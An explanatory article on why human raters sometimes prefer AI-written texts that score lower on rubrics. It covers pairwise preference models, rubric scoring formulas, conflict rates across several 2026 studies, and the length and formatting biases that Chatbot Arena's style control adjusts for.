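# When human raters prefer AI-generated text that fails automated quality criteria

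## What do a preference judgement and a rubric score each measure?

People who build and test language models mostly evaluate the models' writing in one of two ways. In a preference judgement, a rater reads two texts written for the same request and chooses the better one. The other way is to score a single text against a rubric, a written list of criteria that often carry points. When raters prefer the text with the lower rubric score, the pair is a preference–rubric conflict.

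Suppose someone asks for a summary of a drug trial in at most 150 words, without bullet points, opening with the conclusion. Text A does all of this. Text B also opens with the conclusion, but it runs to 210 words and uses bullets. It also mentions that the trial enrolled nobody over 65, an important caveat that A leaves out. Readers prefer B. Whether B is the better summary depends on what the readers' choice and the rubric score each measure, and neither is obvious.

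A large language model that makes preference judgements or assigns rubric scores in place of a person is called an LLM judge. Its choices are evidence about that model, and finding out whether people would choose the same way requires separate evidence.

### Choosing between two texts

The pairwise task is deliberately simple. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) had 15 experienced examiners compare essays by English school pupils and pick the one that showed better performance, with the exam's objectives in mind. The examiners were instructed not to re-mark the essays and did not have to give reasons; "Gut reaction/instinct is fine" was part of the instructions. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people are better at comparing things than at grading them one at a time.

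The best-known version for AI text is *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they like. Visitors don't work from a list of objectives, so each decides what "better" means, whereas it meant something fairly specific to the examiners. Both groups are still making preference judgements.

The plainest summary of such votes is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a text wins, with a tie counted as half. If 70 of 100 readers choose B over A, B's win rate is 70%. But a win rate depends on the opposition, and a mediocre text can build up a fine one against bad rivals. The Bradley–Terry model gets round this by giving every text a single strength score. If A has score a and B has score b, then

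P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If a is 0 and b is 0.85, then a − b is −0.85, exp(0.85) is about 2.34, and A's chance of winning is 1/3.34, or 30%, which matches the vote above. If a third text, C, scores 0.85 above B, it scores 1.7 above A, so the model predicts that C would beat A 85% of the time, even if no reader compared the two. In practice, software starts from the votes and searches for the scores that make them most probable. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, 2026). Chess ratings use the same formula (*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, 2024). The model can compare single texts or, as on chatbot leaderboards, whole language models.

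Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so no point on the scale means "good enough", and two useless texts can differ by 0.85 just as two excellent ones can. The single scale also forces a consistent order. If readers prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Such cycles are easy to imagine with prose, where a reader may weigh length in one pair and accuracy in the next. Fang and colleagues express the restriction as a count of free numbers: ten texts have 45 pairwise win probabilities, and the model describes all of them with nine.

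A vote also does not record the rater's reasons. Seventy votes for B do not show whether raters preferred its caveat, its bullets or its length. Analysts can estimate the effects of length and formatting by adding terms for them to the model.

### Scoring one text against a list

Some criteria are code-checked rules, meaning a program decides whether a text meets them. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built 541 requests from 25 types of such rule, including word limits, a set number of bullet points and a ban on commas. They concede that very few instructions can be fully checked by machine. In their example, a model must end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and does so in bold type. The bold marks are asterisks, so a program looking for the literal phrase records a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a looser check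 that also tries the text with formatting marks, the first line or the last line removed. This check passes some real failures, since a text over its word limit may fit once its first line is removed.

Even a word count depends on a convention for what counts as a word. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) split the text at spaces and count every piece, including headings and formatting marks. This method counts the hyphen before each of B's bullets as a word. The heading "## Summary of findings" adds four words, so a 148-word summary under it comes to 152 and fails.

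Other rules are judged criteria, which a person or an LLM judge must interpret. For example, checking "Opens with the conclusion" requires deciding what the conclusion is. Many of the constraints real users set have no easily verifiable answer, according to *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced a harder set of code-checked tests. When *VerIF* (2025) compared code checks with an LLM judge, code did better on length, format and keywords, and the LLM judge did better on style and content.

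A rule's importance doesn't depend on how easy it is to check. The program counts 210 words whether the limit is a hard requirement or a soft criterion. The limit is a hard requirement if the summary goes into a web form that cuts everything after word 150, because a longer summary is then unusable, however much readers like it. If the requester just wanted something short, the limit is a soft criterion. Meeting it usually goes with quality, but other merits may outweigh it.

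To turn a rubric into a number, evaluators usually apply the formula that Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, set out:

rubric score = (points earned − deductions) / total positive points

*CLR-voyance* (2026) applies the method to clinical advice from language models. It gives each criterion between −10 and +10 points, awards no partial credit, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. A rubric for the summary might look like this.

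| Criterion | Decided by | Points | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 150 words | program | 3 | met | not met |
| No bullet points | program | 2 | met | not met |
| Opens with the conclusion | person or LLM judge | 2 | met | met |
| States the main finding correctly | person or LLM judge | 3 | met | met |
| Makes a claim the trial does not support | person or LLM judge | −4 | absent | absent |

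The positive points total 10. A scores 10/10, or 1, and B scores 5/10, or 0.5. If B had also made an unsupported claim, it would have scored (5 − 4)/10, or 0.1. A text whose deductions exceed its points scores 0, however large the excess.

If the rubric's author had thought of the caveat and given it 6 points, the total would rise to 16. A would score 10/16, or 0.63, and B would score 11/16, or 0.69, reversing their order even though neither text had changed.

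The formula also adds up the criteria as if each were independent of the others. Dhole and colleagues object that real evaluation has prerequisites, alternatives and overrides. In their example, a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, and from then on the scoring should reward recommending other drugs and penalise a careless recommendation of amoxicillin. The summary has the same problem. If 150 words is a hard requirement, B should score zero, but the formula gives it half marks.

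Preference can also influence rubric scores through judged criteria. When a criterion is vague, raters tend to rely on their overall impression of the text. Even when the criteria are clear, a rater who likes a text may score it higher on every one, which education researchers call a halo effect. A score from a rubric made up mostly of judged criteria may therefore partly measure preference.

### Reliability and validity

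Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result, and validity is how well a score measures what its users want it to measure. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a critique of LLM judges, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) write that random error reduces reliability, while systematic error, which shifts scores in one direction, reduces validity.

Examiners' judgements of pupils' essays indicate how much random error a preference judgement carries. Walland and Benton define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between essays. Reliability was 0.38 with four judgements per essay, 0.75 with ten and 0.87 with about nineteen. Human marking against criteria was also noisy, with a reliability of 0.63 for one marker and 0.90 for five under a simplified mark scheme. The two sets of figures come from different formulas, so they can't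 be used to tell which method is more reliable. The exact numbers may not hold for AI text, but there is no reason to think that a few votes would be more reliable there.

Adding votes improved validity less than reliability. As a rough check, Walland and Benton compared the pairwise scores with the same pupils' marks on a second, similar essay. The correlation rose by about a fifth, from 0.61 with four judgements per essay to 0.74 with about nineteen, while reliability more than doubled. Noise in the second essay's marks explains part of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect correlation. But if examiners share a bias, such as a preference for long essays, more votes will only measure that bias more precisely.

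A word counter is the extreme case, since it always returns the same number for the same text. Zhan and colleagues used one to score eleven models that had to answer in an exact number of words, between 5 and 12. The answers had the right length 49.5% of the time when the instruction read "Answer using exactly N words", but 28.9% of the time when it read "Avoid using any number of words other than N", although the target and the counter were the same. The pass rate therefore measures both a model's ability to keep to a length and how well it handles an awkwardly worded instruction.

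Evaluators often don't establish whether their measures are reliable or valid. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models from leading conferences. Of these, 53.4% came with some evidence of validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) argues that the lessons differ depending on whether reliability or validity has failed. An unreliable measure may rest on a sound idea and need better execution, such as more raters, while an invalid one may work well for another purpose.

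A measure can be invalid because it omits something relevant or includes something irrelevant. Rubrics are especially prone to omission, as in the first version above, which had no line for the caveat. Preference judgements are prone to the second problem, because anything on the page can sway a reader, including features unrelated to the summary's quality.

### Why neither can be the standard for the other

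Much research treats one measure as the standard and evaluates the other against it. Chehbouni and colleagues describe how researchers justify using LLM judges by showing that their scores correlate with human scores, although the human scores often come from vague instructions and undefined criteria and may not be valid themselves.

The same reasoning applies to the summary. B's win shows that the rubric is bad if the readers' preference is the standard, but that the readers are bad judges if the rubric is the standard. The same data support either conclusion, depending on the standard. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *JudgmentBench* that each method is itself a definition of quality, so there is no truth about quality independent of method to test them against. AQA's *Comparative Judgement*, a discussion by an English exam board, contrasts this with height. If people rank others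 by height from pairwise comparisons, a tape measure can settle whether they got it right, but no such instrument exists for writing.

Agreement among raters does not show that their preferences reflect quality, because they can all be responding to the same surface cue. Raters also may not agree very often. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers sided with the majority of their peers in 66.2% of cases.

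Because a summary exists for its readers, their preference is the right standard for some purposes, such as building a chatbot that people enjoy using. But raters are often not the people who will use the text, and someone who spends two minutes on a pair is badly placed to know what a doctor will need from it next month. Similarly, a rubric can justifiably fail a text for breaking the requester's rules, but this justification covers only the rules in the request. The request for the trial summary contained three rules but assigned no points. Whoever wrote the rubric set the points, which decided the order of A and B.

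Walland and Benton used a second essay as outside evidence because they did not treat ordinary exam marks as the gold standard. In a follow-up, examiners scored that second essay by comparison instead of by mark scheme, and the pairwise scores predicted it equally well. This makes it less likely that the correlation was a by-product of one scoring method. But the check used the same two methods, so it would not detect an error common to both.

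### What could explain the readers' choice

The readers may be wrong about B. It is longer and its bullets look organised, which someone in a hurry can mistake for substance. The caveat might also be false if nobody checked it against the trial. But a reader who never saw the 150-word limit gave a fair answer to the question they were asked, and the fault lies with whoever designed the comparison.

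Alternatively, the rubric may be wrong. Its author may have forgotten the caveat, or given three points to a limit that the requester meant as a rough guide. The error can also be in a single check, such as a program that counts hyphens as words and fails a text that any person would pass.

Noise is another possible explanation, and worth ruling out early. If six out of ten readers chose B, that is weak evidence that readers prefer it, because ten coin tosses give six or more heads 38% of the time. Sixty out of a hundred is stronger evidence, because a hundred tosses give sixty or more heads only about 3% of the time. Noise in the rubric score is easier to overlook because a score of 0.5 looks exact. Two careful markers can disagree about whether a text opens with its conclusion, and in this rubric that item alone changes the score by 0.2.

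The last possibility is that both results are right but measure different things that matter. The doctor who reads the summary needs the caveat about patients over 65, but the editor who ordered it has room for only 150 words. Collecting more votes won't resolve this conflict, and averaging the two numbers would hide it. The best outcome is a new summary that drops something less useful to fit the caveat within the limit. If that isn't possible, someone has to decide whether the doctor's need or the editor's takes priority.

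More than one of these explanations can be true at the same time. Some readers may have chosen B for the caveat and others for the bullets, and each choice counted as one vote for B.

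## How often do raters and rubrics disagree?

Few studies collect human preferences and rubric results for the same pairs of texts. In those that do, the two conflict on anywhere from 8% to about half of the pairs. The rate depends largely on how the researchers chose the pairs and who applied the rubric. Part of any conflict rate also comes from noise in the raters' votes.

### Lawyers using both methods

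JudgmentBench, which Yang and colleagues released in May 2026, compares rubric scoring with preference judgements on legal work. Its 30 tasks come from the legal AI company Harvey and include drafting a checklist for a stock purchase and finding the weaknesses in a motion. Legal experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience supplied 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preference judgements.

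Yang and colleagues built deliberately subtle differences in quality into the texts so that neither method had to serve as the standard for the other. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the texts, under a prompt that set six qualities, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis, to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The researchers then tested whether each method recovered that order. GPT-5.4, used as an LLM judge to pick the better text, chose excellent over good in 69 of 100 pairs and good over intermediate in 67.

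| Lawyers' results | Preference judgements | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the text from the higher quality level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Chance would give a win rate of 50%. To calculate the rank correlation for each task, Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' judgements, used them to rank the three quality levels, and compared that ranking with the intended one. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match, and −1 means the lawyers' ranking reverses the intended order.

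The two methods look much further apart on the correlation than on the win rate because pooling votes reduces random error. On average, 17 lawyers voted on each pair of levels. If each vote matches the intended order two times in three, the majority matches it about 92% of the time. Pooling can't correct a rubric whose criteria don't capture the difference between levels. The correlation is also a coarse measure, because with three levels and no ties it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 for any one task.

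The rubrics missed most of the difference. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion, texts from different levels earned the same points. In the rest, the better level had only a small advantage. Excellent texts earned more points than good ones in 13.3% of comparisons and fewer in 11.1%. If a criterion only requires the filing deadlines, for example, a text that analyses them well earns the same point as one that barely analyses them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics might have done better, so the result applies more to these 30 rubrics than to rubrics in general.

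LLM judges also recovered the order better by preference than by rubric. GPT-5.4 had a win rate of 59.9% by preference and 42.7% by rubric, which is worse than chance. This was partly because it deducted more points from the better texts, an average of 3.0 from excellent ones and 1.9 from intermediate ones. Without the deductions, it put excellent above intermediate on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 89.0% by preference, well above the lawyers' 66.9%. But always choosing the longer text would have reached 99.3%, so Claude's higher rate doesn't make it a better judge of legal work.

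### The length test

Excellent texts were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. To test how much length explained the lawyers' choices, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of them to repeat 300 comparisons with the same excellent texts but longer versions of the weaker ones. The model wrote each new version, which was longer than the excellent text by about as many words as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent text had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version would have about 1,400.

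The excellent text's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues divide the original win rate into chance, a part associated with length (L) and a remainder (Q). They assume that reversing the lengths reverses L and leaves Q alone:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length is associated with 13.3 of the 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. That share is uncertain because there were only 12 lawyers, and its 95% interval is roughly 44% to 94%.

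The test doesn't show that the lawyers mistook length for quality, because a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and the request for more words may have led the model to add something useful to the weaker text. Lawyers also chose the text from the higher level about as often in the comparisons with the smallest original gaps in length (64.0%) as in those with the largest (65.7%).

With length balanced, the equations imply a win rate of 57.0%, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. The two figures come from different sets of comparisons, but they suggest that much of the advantage of preference judgements in this dataset is associated with length. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years in practice recovered the intended order less often than the 14 with four to seven years, with win rates of 55.7% and 74.3% respectively. Senior lawyers may be less impressed by length, or they may value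 different things from those in the prompt.

None of this gives a conflict rate for individual pairs. Each lawyer used only one method on a task, and because the model had written 50 versions at every quality level, two lawyers rarely saw the same text. A rough estimate is possible on the assumption that the two results for a pair have nothing in common except their tendency to favour the higher level. They then conflict when one goes the intended way and the other doesn't:

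0.669 × 0.458 + 0.331 × 0.542 ≈ 0.49

On that assumption, preferences and rubric scores would conflict on nearly half of all pairs. The true rate is probably lower, because a version that turned out well would tend both to win votes and to score well on the rubric.

### Texts written to the rubric

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) found human preferences much closer to the rubric. It tests whether chatbots offer useful help that the user hasn't asked for, particularly at the end of a conversation. In one example, a user preparing an event installation signs off by mentioning that the car needs loading the next day. A friendly goodbye would add nothing, so the rubric rewards a reply like a suggestion to pack the car in reverse order of installation, so that the first things needed come out first.

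For each conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one answer without seeing the rubric and another with the rubric in its instructions. Eight paid online raters compared the answers without knowing which was which. They chose the rubric-guided answer in 115 (80%) of the 144 comparisons that did not end in a tie.

Preference and rubric didn't necessarily conflict in the other 20%, since a model can read a rubric and still fail it. The closest thing to a conflict rate comes from conversations in which an LLM judge had failed the plain answer. Raters chose the failed answer in 14 of 80 of these comparisons (17.5%), even though the rubric-guided answer could not score lower. Where the plain answer had passed, raters preferred the rubric-guided answer in 26 of 37 comparisons, even though it could not score higher. The score has only three grades (fail, partial and pass), so it can't distinguish a good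 answer from a better one.

The design favoured agreement because raters had to say which answer was "more helpful and proactive", the quality the rubric rewards. Someone who finds unrequested advice annoying might have voted differently if asked which reply they would rather receive. The sample was also small, at 45 conversations. One rater, who spent a median of 20 seconds on each comparison, chose the rubric-guided answer only 20% of the time. Excluding that rater raises the overall figure from 80% to 89.5%.

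The contrast with the legal study makes sense given how each team made its pairs. The legal texts in each pair mostly met or missed the same criteria, so the rubrics gave little basis for choosing between them. Harfi and colleagues compared an answer written to meet the rubric with one that often did not address its criteria. A conflict rate measured on one kind of pair is therefore a poor guide to the rate on the other.

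### How much conflict comes from noise

Even a rubric that always scores the better text higher will conflict with a rater who makes a mistake. Agreement between raters gives an idea of how often raters make mistakes. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time.

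Assume that each expert picks the better report with probability r and that their errors are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

r² + (1 − r)² = 0.714

This gives r ≈ 0.83. Each expert is wrong about 17% of the time, so even a perfect rubric would conflict with one expert on about 17% of pairs. A rubric that is right 90% of the time conflicts with the expert whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

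0.83 × 0.10 + 0.17 × 0.90 ≈ 0.24

A conflict rate of 24% is therefore compatible with a rubric that is right more often than the rater.

The lawyers' votes allow a rough check of the formula. They favoured the higher quality level 66.9% of the time, so the formula predicts that two lawyers will agree on 55.7% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues report 55.3% agreement. However, the lawyers mostly saw different versions of the texts, so their errors were more likely to be independent than if they had read the same pair.

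The 17% is a minimum because it assumes that all pairs are equally hard. At the opposite extreme, the experts always choose the better report in 43% of pairs and toss a coin on the other 57%. Two experts still agree about 71% of the time, on all of the easy pairs and half of the rest. But one expert conflicts with the perfect rubric on half of the coin-toss pairs, or 29% of all pairs. Mistakes that the experts share can raise this rate of conflict further.

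Adding votes reduces conflict with the rubric when raters' errors are independent. If all pairs are also equally hard, a majority of three experts would conflict with a perfect rubric on 8% of pairs, compared with 17% for a single expert. With a rubric that is 90% accurate, the rate would fall from 24% to 16%. More votes don't help on pairs where raters are guessing at random.

Some of the noise comes from raters changing their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers to questions from their own chat histories, then repeated some of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Participants could also choose "about the same", so some of the changes may be moves to a tie. With so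 few repeats, the true rate could plausibly be from about 57% to 77%. When a rater switches from one answer to the other, a fixed rubric score must conflict with one of the two choices.

Measured disagreement also depends on how ties are handled. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict on 44.0% of comparisons and opposite verdicts on only 10.0%. In the rest, one saw a tie and the other had a preference. Yang and colleagues told their lawyers to choose a side even when it "feels like a coin toss". Forcing a choice gets the most information from each vote, but it also makes indifferent raters appear to disagree.

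Rubric scores are also noisy, so 90% may be a generous assumption. When several lawyers scored the same legal text, their agreement was 0.442 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a study by Harfi and colleagues, human raters and an LLM judge used the same rubrics, and the majority of the raters gave the same grade as the judge on 29 of 45 answers. Only three of the 16 disagreements were between pass and fail.

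### Studies that count pair by pair

*RubricBench* (2026) has the lowest conflict rate. Two people used a rubric to compare the texts in 100 pairs, and the researchers checked their choices against existing preference labels. The choices matched the labels 92.0% of the time when people had written the rubrics and 61.0% of the time when a language model had. The conflict rate was therefore 8% or 39%, depending only on who wrote the rubric.

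The 8% is below the minimum that noise alone would produce for the research reports, so these pairs were probably easier to tell apart. Lv and colleagues deliberately kept the two best reports for each question, so the comparisons were close. The RubricBench raters also consulted a rubric when choosing between texts but did not add up points, so their overall impressions could still influence the result.

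In most other studies an LLM judge applies the rubric, so a conflict with human raters may come from the rubric or from how the judge applies it. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts rank research reports and compared the rankings with an LLM judge's scores for coverage, relevance and citations. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) compares an LLM judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 2,000 pairs of search-result sets, which pose a similar problem although they are not single texts.

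| Source | Rubric or score | Applied by | Match with human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RubricBench* | rubrics written by people | people | 92.0% |
| *RubricBench* | rubrics written by a model | people | 61.0% |
| *RubricBench* | rubrics written by people | LLM judge | 83.0% |
| *RubricBench* | rubrics written by a model | LLM judge | 54.0% |
| Lv and colleagues | one general rubric for all reports | LLM judge | 48.8% |
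| Lv and colleagues | a rubric written by GPT-5 for each question | LLM judge | 60.8% |
| Hwang and colleagues | coverage, relevance and citations | LLM judge | 51.6% |
| *From Relevance to Utility* | full search rubric | LLM judge | 79.3% |

A general rubric for research reports matched human preferences no more often than chance. Rubrics written for the particular question did better, and training a model on human preferences to write them raised agreement to 65.7%. Lv and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to ambiguous pairs of reports, because their experts agreed with one another only 71.4% of the time, which they treat as a practical ceiling.

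But they compared the rubric scores with the majority vote of three experts, which is less noisy than a single vote. If all pairs are equally hard, a perfect rubric would match the majority about 92% of the time. That figure falls to 71% only in the extreme case where experts choose at random on every pair that isn't obvious. The 34% of pairs still in conflict could therefore include many real errors by the rubric or the LLM judge.

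Other figures that Hwang and colleagues collected also show that human disagreement explains only part of the conflict. On one set of scientific answers, people agreed with one another 68% of the time, but LLM-judged scores matched their preferences only 50% of the time. On another set, the figures were 84% and 75%. But Hwang and colleagues' own experts agreed on 55.0% of comparisons, barely more often than the scores matched them. Those experts could award ties, so the mismatches include cases where the experts had a preference and the scores were tied, or the reverse.

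Averages can also hide disagreements over individual texts. A chatbot leaderboard may rank systems in much the same order as human raters do even if its scores favor the wrong answer in many individual pairs, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Hwang and colleagues recommend using overall preferences mainly to check such rankings of systems. For single reports, the correlation between the scores and the experts' rankings was only 0.25, rising to 0.36 where the experts agreed.

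Many pairs also have nearly equal rubric scores, and leaving them out changes the conflict rate. *Rubricon* (2026) compares automatically written rubrics with human preferences only on pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.10. For one method, this left 1,966 of 3,441 comparisons. The two drug-trial summaries scored 0.63 and 0.69 under the version of the rubric that rewarded the caveat, so this cutoff would exclude them.

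Comparing pairs of texts that differ in only one respect is a better way to learn how raters treat broken rules. *AD4EDU* (Psychias and Gao, 2026) did this with audio descriptions, which explain university lecture slides to students who can't see them. Its standard has 45 rules, 14 of which a program can check. Four blind or low-vision raters judged 400 pairs of descriptions. In 250 of the pairs, the descriptions gave the same facts but differed in a single category, such as style, terminology or length. The raters did not reliably prefer the descriptions that followed the standard, and the mismatch was most notable for length.

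## Which rules on length, format and instructions do raters let a text break?

The audio-description raters departed most clearly from the written standard on length, which is also the surface feature with the largest measured effect on chatbot users' votes. Lists, headings and bold type matter much less, and emojis hardly at all. People seem stricter about explicit instructions, at least when asked to judge by them, but there is much less evidence on this.

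Most of the data on length and formatting comes from people who set no rule about either. Someone who asks a chatbot why the sky is blue, for example, rarely adds a word limit. Their vote shows how much they like a longer answer, not how readily they would forgive one that broke a limit. The two are related because raters vote against an answer for running over only if they care more about the limit than about what the extra words offer.

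### How strongly length sways votes

The data company Scale AI runs a chat application that sometimes shows users two replies side by side, without naming the models, and asks which they prefer. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the reply on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. A token is a word or part of a word, and 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words.

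Users could also answer "both good" or "both bad". If the side of the screen a reply appears on makes no difference, the remaining 13% of these comparisons were ties. Counting each tie as half a win would then give the longer reply a win rate of 73.5%.

That is a big advantage, but the difference in length is also large, about ten times the whole drug-trial summary. The figures also combine the effect of length with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. If better models write more, longer replies will win more often even among users who don't care about length. Separating these effects requires a statistical adjustment.

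### Style control, step by step

This problem had appeared on Chatbot Arena a year earlier. In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked level with much larger ones, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected from using them. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction called style control.

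LMSYS added a term to the Bradley–Terry model for each of four features of the answers: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. With length alone, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γz)))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two systems, z is how much longer A's answer is than B's in this comparison, and γ (gamma) is the effect of length on the vote. If γ is zero, the formula is the same as before.

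To calculate z, LMSYS divides the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS divides the difference between two answers' lengths by their combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for more between short answers than between long ones. The fraction is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. For drug-trial summaries of 210 and 150 words, it is 0.17. LMSYS then normalises these fractions to make the four features comparable. Scale AI's version of style control uses the plain difference in tokens, so it treats a gap of 20 tokens the same way in any pair.

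Software estimates γ and the systems' strengths together from the votes. It can separate them because each system's answers vary in length. If a system beats a given rival more often when its answer is the longer one, the extra wins count as an effect of length, while a system that wins just as often with the shorter answer gets credit for strength.

The leaderboard then ranks systems by strength alone, as if their answers had the same length and formatting. Suppose system X beats system Y 60% of the time, which corresponds to a total of 0.405 in the formula. If X's answers are one normalised unit longer than Y's and γ is 0.249, as LMSYS estimated, length accounts for 0.249 of that total and strength for the remaining 0.156. With equally long answers, X's predicted win rate would be about 54%.

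Controlling for all four features moved some systems a long way in the rankings. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. The leader, a version of ChatGPT, stayed first. Scale AI found similar movements in 2025. When it controlled for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to write long answers, dropped from first to fourth.

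### Lists, headings, bold type and emojis

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues repeated the Arena analysis with extra terms for emojis and tone (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). The table gives the estimated effect of each feature in both analyses. The last column converts the 2025 estimates into the chance that an answer wins if it has one more unit of the feature, all else equal. Under the usual normalisation, one unit is one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary gap between two answers.

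| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Chance of winning with one unit more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 55.9% |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 50.5% |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.014 | 50.3% |
| Emojis | not included | −0.004 | 49.9% |

Formatting looks more important when the analysis ignores length. In the 2024 analysis, leaving out length more than triples the effect of lists, to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so much of the lists' apparent appeal comes from the extra length. Leaving out formatting only raises the effect of length from 0.249 to 0.267. If the readers of the drug-trial summaries resemble Arena's visitors, B's extra 60 words probably helped it more than its bullets did.

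A small average effect can hide strong reactions. Bullets suit a packing list but not a letter of condolence, and a single estimate for all requests averages over both. Likewise, the effect of emojis could be small because nobody cares about them, or because the reactions of people who enjoy them and people who can't stand them offset each other. A cheerful tone had a larger effect than emojis, but still a small one.

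A system can also lose votes when its output lacks formatting. Scale AI used the raw output of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which did not consistently contain Markdown, the plain-text marks that chat software displays as headings, lists and bold type. Both models ranked low. Controlling for Markdown alone moved o3 from 9th to 5th, but it fell back to 9th when Scale AI also controlled for length and loading time.

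### Why the adjusted score is not automatically truer

The result for loading time is a good reason to be careful with these estimates. Scale AI found that users preferred replies that took longer to load, though people probably don't enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may subconsciously take a delay as a sign of deeper thought, but accepts that something the analysis did not measure could explain the result. Perhaps the slower replies were better in some way that the formula leaves out.

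LMSYS acknowledges the same doubt about length. A step-by-step explanation makes the answer to a reasoning question longer and better. If voters prefer an answer for its explanation, the formula attributes that preference to length, because it has no term for the quality of an explanation.

Suppose one system habitually adds caveats to drug-trial summaries, like the one about patients over 65, and another habitually repeats itself. If their answers are equally long, style control deducts the same amount from both, since γ is the same for every system. The deduction reflects the average effect of extra words on votes, so it is too large for the system whose words are useful and may be too small for the one that pads. Even the experiment that deliberately reversed the lengths of legal texts could not show how much of the lawyers' preference for longer ones was a mistake.

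The adjusted and unadjusted scores suit different purposes. A developer who plans to cap every answer at 150 words has good reason to look at the adjusted score, although a system that does well when lengths match may still be bad at writing to a cap. Someone who will read the answers at whatever length the system produces may learn more from the unadjusted score, provided the voters wanted roughly what that reader wants. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which would at least remove any systematic link between an answer's quality and its length.

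### How the site adjusts its rankings now

Chatbot Arena has since become a company called Arena, which still uses style control. Arena's *FAQ* describes its ratings as a Bradley–Terry model with additional features for style. The company publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without the adjustment, so readers can see how much difference it makes. The company, then called LMArena, also released its ranking code, including the part for style control, as an open-source package.

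The adjustment does not work equally well for every kind of request. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes differently on questions that needed a web search. It made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default on the leaderboard for those questions while it studied the difference.

In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats, and found two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to correct for each bias. The correction for position is easier to defend than the one for length, because appearing on the left can't make an answer better.

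Arena introduced a factuality ranking in July 2026, mainly out of concern that a stylish answer can hide errors, one of the problems that style control is meant to guard against. It still wrote that "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do," since good formatting and prose help people to understand an answer. Arena's software extracts the checkable claims from both answers, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins on factuality. The combined ranking gives this result a weight of 25% and human votes 75%.

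The factuality results don't penalise length itself. An answer with two false claims out of twenty gets about the same average as an answer with one out of ten, although the longer answer misleads its reader twice. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that factuality is off by default and users have to select it.

### When a text ignores an explicit instruction

None of the votes so far shows how people treat a text that breaks a rule they know about. Haverals and Martin (2026) examined this directly in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, using *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book by the French writer Raymond Queneau that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways. They asked people to compare passages from Barbara Wright's English translation with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles.

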